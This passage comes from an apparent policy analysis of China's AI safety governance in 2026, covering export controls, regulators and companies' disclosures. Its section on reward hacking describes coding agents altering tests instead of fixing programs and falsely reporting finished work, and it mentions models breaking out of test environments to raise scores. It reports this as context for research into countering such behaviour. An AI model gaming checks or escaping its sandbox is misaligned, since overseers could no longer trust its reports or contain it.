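
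A published frontier risk policy would be stronger evidence of progress than a reply to CAICT, because outsiders could compare the policy with what the company did. A useful policy would name the dangerous abilities the company tests for, the results that would delay or prevent a release, and the person who decides. Z.ai did part of this for GLM-5.3 by publishing the model's hacking scores and the reason for the delay, but a decision about one model doesn't commit the company to anything for the next.

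#### ByteDance's new department

In August 2026, TikTok's owner, ByteDance, reportedly set up a department for AI data and *anquan*. It ranks alongside Seed, the company's AI research division, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head, Wang Yinglei, used to oversee platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026).

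A high rank could help a safety team resist pressure to launch a product. But the department grew out of a 2023 data team, and the work TechNode describes is finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. Cheng's *After Seed and Flow, ByteDance builds a new AI unit around data* translates *anquan* as "security" and connects the change to ByteDance's growing need for training data. Clean data can make a model safer, but there is little sign so far that the department will test models for dangerous abilities or be able to stop a release.

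#### Teaching models not to cheat

Companies have a more immediate incentive to work on reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards in training without properly doing the task. For example, if a developer rewards a coding agent whenever its program passes a set of tests, the agent might learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. This makes the agent a worse product, and may also teach it that evading its supervisors earns rewards.

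Wagner and Lindblad reported in October 2026 on how DeepSeek reduces reward hacking by agents. Z.ai also studied the problem while training GLM-5.3. It used a separate AI agent as a grader, which it built without showing the agent the model answer. Z.ai counted the grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected both an untouched task and an unfinished one. These checks should expose a grader that approves everything, but they are less likely to catch a clever shortcut that looks like finished work.

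This research is directly relevant to the incidents described in the third edition of the Framework, in which models broke out of test environments to raise their scores. It is also the kind of safety work companies are most likely to do voluntarily, because customers notice when an agent falsely reports that it has finished a job, whereas companies gain no similar benefit from withholding a popular model.

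### The export controls of October 2026

The Chinese government has one tool, export controls, that could stop a release whether or not the developer agrees. Officials led by the Ministry of Commerce had been discussing limits on foreign access to China's best models with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai since June 2026. The options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. RANE's *China Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026), which summarizes a Reuters report, says that officials were considering both open-weight and closed models.

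Regulators had motives besides safety, and safety may not have been the main one. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* reports that they wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and leading start-ups.

On 16 October, the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft in MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026). The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may not export or need a licence to export. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The public could comment until 15 November.

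The Commerce Ministry gave its reasons in a Q&A the same day. It wanted to stop "non-state actors" from obtaining AI that could attack critical infrastructure, and to keep AI "always under human control". It also spoke of preventing technology from getting out of control (*shikong*), which here mostly means the state losing control over who has a technology, not a machine escaping its operators. The draft would ban exports of AI that generates and mutates malicious code by itself and of some technology related to disease-causing microbes. It would require a licence for AI that helps find software flaws.

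Other items have more to do with state secrets and industrial advantage. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists bans on exporting the core technology behind models trained on China's most sensitive data and behind agents that serve national defence.

#### How the draft treats open weights

Wagner and Lindblad conclude that the controls are "not the end of open weight", and the official texts support this. The ministries exempt any technology that is already public through open-sourcing or academic papers, so the draft would not apply to models that people can already download. New open releases would qualify for automatic licences, which the Commerce Ministry says would basically let companies export as soon as they file. The table shows how the ministry's explanation treats the main ways a Chinese model can reach foreign users.

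| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Website, app or API (a connection that lets other software use the model) | Not covered |
| Small version that runs on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Technology already published openly | Not covered |
| New open release | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Restricted model installed elsewhere abroad | Export licence |

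An open release would face less scrutiny than installing a model on a server abroad for one known customer. This is an odd way to prevent misuse, because a company can monitor its API customers and usually knows who has installed its model abroad, but does not know who downloads an open release. The arrangement makes more sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from acquiring valuable technology in private deals while keeping the diplomatic and commercial benefits of openness. The ministry also promised to ease exports that share technology among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

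A model like GLM-5.3 could fall into both categories. Technology that helps find software flaws is restricted, so the developer might get an automatic licence to publish the weights. Technology that generates malicious code autonomously is banned from export, and no licence is available. The ministry says that most of the listed technologies have specific technical thresholds. Where it sets the threshold for malicious code could matter more to open-weight developers than the promise of automatic licences.

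#### Registration starts at once

From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any listed technology. This applies when they transfer ownership abroad, license a technology for use abroad, or come under foreign control. They must name the recipient, the destination, the technology's purpose and the expected price.

These questions suit a sale better than an open release, which has no particular recipient and usually no price. None of them is about whether the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

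DeepSeek and MiniMax soon completed the process for open releases and overseas licensing, according to a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV (*China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*, 2026). The account said AI companies could carry on with their commercial plans "as usual" (quoted in Stan, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, 2026). The announcement came only six days after the draft, so it was probably meant to calm developers and foreign customers.

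In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke argues that Beijing is making clear it can shut off the flow of open models, though it isn't doing so now. The legal mechanism supports her reading, because once open releases need a licence of any kind, the Commerce Ministry can make the automatic licence conditional on safety tests or require individual approval for models above a certain capability. Either change would make a trade rule a check on dangerous releases, but only if it came before the model was published, since the draft exempts anything already public.

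## How much weight does catastrophic risk carry beside growth and content control?

The October export controls help explain why observers disagree about how seriously Beijing takes catastrophic risk, because both sides can cite them. The Commerce Ministry justified its draft partly by the need to keep AI under human control, but the draft also protects state secrets and solar technology. A better test of the two views is to compare what each predicts about enforcement, money, staff, required tests and delayed releases with what has happened.

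### Four readings of the same policy

Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment and Concordia AI think concern about catastrophic risk has risen and is entering institutions, and MIRI's memo makes a similar case. Sheehan and Singer saw growing worry about open models and loss of control in the Framework's second edition. But in May 2026, Sheehan told ChinaTalk that although safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, officials had not made up their minds about it. People involved in the second edition had told him much the same in September 2025.

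Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the July 2026 World AI Conference, writes in the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) that regulators still focus mainly on information security and political content, and that loss of control is largely absent from companies' priorities. In the same publication, Paul Triolo, who also attended, describes a "major evolution in thinking" about safety. They may be describing different people, since Graylin relies heavily on companies and on contacts close to the regulators, while Triolo writes mostly about research institutes and standards bodies.

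Channing Lee also puts political control first. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) describes a tension between speed and the Party's control of information, data and social order. Lee's best evidence is State Security Minister Chen Yixin's September essay warning about American models. Chen lists six categories of risk, starting with political security, which includes the danger that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. Kevin Allison similarly says in *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) that Beijing's "overriding concern" is protecting the Party.

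A third possibility, which CNA reported in September 2026, is that officials see AI as powerful but governable, and so expect to manage its dangers without slowing it down. Tech Policy Press traces this attitude to official doctrine. The 2023 measures on generative AI commit the state to "equal emphasis on development and security", and Xi said in 2014 that each depends on the other.

Discussing AI safety may also serve a diplomatic purpose for China. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares China's approach to the 2024 Geneva talks with past climate dialogues, which were technical discussions but also helped stabilize relations with Washington.

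The table shows what each reading would lead one to expect.

| Reading | Enforcement and required tests | Money and staff | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern is entering institutions | Tests for weapons misuse and loss of control, with penalties | Budgets and evaluators for frontier risks | Dangerous test results delay or stop a model |
| Political content comes first | Tests and penalties mostly about banned content | Mostly for content and data review | Delays over politics, few over weapons |
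| AI is powerful but governable | Narrow rules, which regulators tighten after incidents | Mostly for adoption, some for monitoring | Short delays while developers fix problems |
| Safety talk serves diplomacy | Few duties at home | Mostly for conferences and dialogues | No delay that costs China an advantage |

### Enforcement and required tests

Evidence from enforcement mostly supports the view that content control comes first. Most of the CAC's 2026 campaign against AI abuse had little to do with severe harm, and the registration tests require questions on political content but none on weapons. China Media Project found that one set of sample questions, written with help from a body involved in drafting the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

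Tests of Chinese models suggest that developers put more effort into preventing the failures regulators check for. In 2025, China Media Project asked three chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Z.ai and DeepSeek named none and said instead that the government was working hard to preserve every ethnic group's culture. Alibaba's model suggested some programmes but also praised the government's work. In CAICT's tests that year, coding models from the same three companies resisted only about half of the requests to rewrite code for a malicious purpose. The comparison is rough because the models and tests differed, and because a sensitive topic is easier to recognize than malicious code.

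Officials may still care about other dangers. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese laboratories' tests for frontier risks were far below the level of American ones, partly because laboratories that had to comply with government rules were less inclined to add voluntary tests. Graylin and colleagues also report that developers treat safety as a compliance obligation and already find the rules burdensome. If so, a requirement to test for weapons knowledge could change companies' behaviour quickly, because they are used to organizing their work around the CAC's requirements.

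Concern about content explains the newer rules on agents less well. Regulators issued guidelines on agents and planned a mandatory standard soon after OpenClaw spread, which is consistent with their seeing AI as governable and responding to each problem as it appears. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the Asia Society publication, sees the same pattern in 2023, when the State Council told regulators to identify new risks, issue narrow prohibitions and avoid discouraging good-faith innovation.

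Sheehan describes a sequence of "control, harness, govern". With AI, the Party first secured its control over information, from 2021 to 2023. It then promoted use of the technology across the economy, and it has recently begun to address wider social effects, such as addiction to AI companions. On this account, content control came first but need not remain the main concern. Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official on the same podcast, expects a broader crackdown like the one that hit China's internet companies after years when the state had asked little of them beyond censorship. Sheehan's sequence fits the history of China's internet well, but the third phase could focus on jobs and children and leave out catastrophic risk.

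It is also unclear which body would stop a dangerous model. Triolo considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most capable evaluator in China, but sees little public evidence that it can demand access to a company's model before release or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be judging its competitors. Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside assessments, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. A developer that is free to choose its assessor can avoid a strict one. According to the same report, China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, as Anthropic has proposed.

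The CAC's public notice counts only the services it has registered, so it would not show if the CAC had rejected a model for having too much knowledge of pathogens. The known penalties are therefore better evidence of what regulators want to publicize than of everything they have done.

### Money and people

The State Council's "AI+" initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and new smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Lee. The Framework's call to study catastrophic risk came with no deadline. The Carnegie Endowment reports that DeepSeek's success in early 2025 gave Chinese leaders confidence, and that they encouraged local governments to speed up the use of AI in critical infrastructure.

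Local officials have their own reasons to favour growth. Graylin reports that regional leaders are judged on jobs, growth in business and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. Attracting an AI company helps an official on the first three. Delaying a risky project earns little credit even if it prevents a disaster, because nobody can see that the disaster would have happened.

Spending on safety is much harder to measure. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports Concordia AI's count of 57 papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from around 36 in June 2025. Concordia AI identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities, and found that Shanghai AI Laboratory had co-authored about a tenth of the papers. The 58% increase in less than a year is a sign of interest, but the count doesn't show whether safety's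 share of all AI research grew or whether the government paid for the increase.

Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs to apply for. Chinese charities are not an obvious alternative source of funding. They received 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but EconoTimes points out that this category doesn't list AI safety separately. Foreign nonprofits can fund work in China only through a registered office or a Chinese partner. Most researchers therefore need a university or state-backed laboratory, whose priorities will influence what they study.

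The published figures don't show how many people at the CAC or elsewhere in government can test a frontier model. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats such capacity as a problem for both China and the United States. It argues that an agreement between leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorize action.

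None of TC260's six priorities for 2026 mentions loss of control or alignment by name. Two of them, agents and guardrails, could be counted on a generous reading, since either standard could cover a model that resists control. But titles are a poor guide to content. According to AI Safety in China, the first standard on the priority list in TC260's study of agents is a general security framework. Zero to two of the six priorities therefore concern frontier risk, depending on how the drafters fill in the details.

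### What companies have begun to do

Until recently, Chinese developers published very little about safety. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis that found safety reports for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 model releases between 2021 and mid-September 2026. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* proposed in 2025 judging companies by whether they kept their promises. By then, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was also patchy. DeepSeek also did not join a second round of the domestic pledge.

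Several companies have since done more, according to Thorbecke:

- Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, with outside evaluations of frontier risks, the first from a major Chinese AI company.
- DeepSeek had outside assessors examine the risk of people losing control of its V4 Pro model. Lee had written in September that DeepSeek reportedly tested for frontier risks but kept the results private.
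- Alibaba added new safeguards to its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed.
- Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Moonshot's decision is the most informative because the company gave up an ability that some customers would have wanted. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related data from its training material and reinforcement learning exercises, and said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A change made in training also affects downloaded copies, unlike a filter on the company's own service, but a determined attacker could still retrain the model.

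Moonshot's motive is less clear, because it announced the change eight days after the Commerce Ministry proposed to ban exports of AI that generates malware. The company may have been worried about misuse or wanted to avoid the ban. Either way, the model became less dangerous, and if the proposed ban influenced Moonshot, the state changed a model's abilities before release without requiring a safety test. Alibaba's closed model is weaker evidence of concern, because laboratory leaders at the July conference described the company's more closed approach to some models as a business decision.

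Thorbecke says the pressure on companies comes from debates abroad and, increasingly, from policy at home. Z.ai's Tang Jie has also said that recursive self-improvement will require international cooperation to guarantee safety for the whole world. His statement is more specific than the general support for safety evaluation that Xiao Qian reported, but it doesn't commit Z.ai to stopping at any particular point.

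### Is it mostly about chips?

Several people at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that American chip controls make AI less safe, because developers short of computing power test less thoroughly. The argument serves the companies' interests, and the request Graylin heard most often was for removal from US sanctions and export-control lists. The argument could still be true, since thorough tests of a large model use expensive chips.

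But a laboratory with more chips might use them all to train a better model. The United States limits the supply, but Gewirtz says Chinese regulators have also forbidden some purchases of Nvidia chips because they worry about depending on the United States. If officials accept having fewer chips for the sake of self-reliance, they can't regard the loss of safety testing as a decisive problem.

Diplomacy explains some official statements well, including the promises of cooperation before summits. It does not explain why the government added AI to a domestic emergency plan, or why Xi discussed it with the Politburo as a matter of public safety. China's rejection of Anthropic's proposed slowdown is weak evidence that the government is unconcerned about catastrophic risk, because even a government that greatly feared losing control of AI might refuse a plan designed by a foreign competitor. Lian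 Jye Su of the research firm Omdia says in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies, because it regards AI as a "core sovereignty capability".

### "Regulate your own laboratories first"

Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* (May 2026) reports that in unofficial meetings, Chinese experts answer American doubts about their sincerity by questioning why Washington presents itself as the leader on AI safety. They say China has rules covering many sectors and agencies, while the United States lacks even a basic federal framework for AI. They argue that if Americans really fear frontier AI, they should govern their own companies before asking others to slow down. Some add that Washington seeks guardrails when its technological lead is small and relies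 on pressure when the lead is large.

American participants reply that the United States has rules even without one comprehensive federal law. They cite California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and federal consumer protection and cybersecurity rules. They also argue that frontier models create new kinds of risk that existing law was not designed for, and that governments can't wait for a catastrophe before acting.

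The Chinese side has a good point that China's legal duties are stronger than America's. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, an interview with Concordia AI's chief executive, Brian Tse, describes China's required tests for consumer AI products as stronger than any American requirement, though about equal to what leading American companies do voluntarily. But those tests mostly check content, so China's strongest duties cover the least dangerous risks. The US government can also act without an AI law, as it did in June 2026 with export controls on Anthropic's models, but such controls restrict who may use a model and don't require its developer to test it.

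Voluntary safety work in the United States depends on very few companies. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* reports the argument that most of the safety gap between American and Chinese developers disappears once OpenAI and Anthropic are left out. Adam Gleave of the research organization FAR.AI found those two companies' models the hardest to trick into breaking their rules. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier to trick, and Chinese models were easier still, so some gap remains. Good practice at two companies doesn't bind the rest, which makes the Chinese demand for American regulation more reasonable, but voluntary steps by Tencent and Moonshot don't bind other Chinese companies either.

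### What outsiders can't see

Much of the evidence that could settle the dispute is not public, so its absence is a weak argument for either side. Officials can give companies instructions privately, and state media publish only summaries of Politburo study sessions. A ministry could have tested whether models can help with weapons and kept the results secret with good reason, because an attacker might learn from a detailed report which model to use. Officials could also have ignored the Framework's advice without anyone outside knowing.

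Interviews also have limits. In July 2026, laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to close their models. At the same time, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that officials and major technology companies had discussed restrictions on foreign access. Graylin offered three explanations: the laboratories had not yet heard, the government was divided, or the planned restrictions were narrower than a general move to closed models. He had good access to the companies but could not tell at the time which was right. The draft published in October, which provides automatic licences for open releases, best fits the third.
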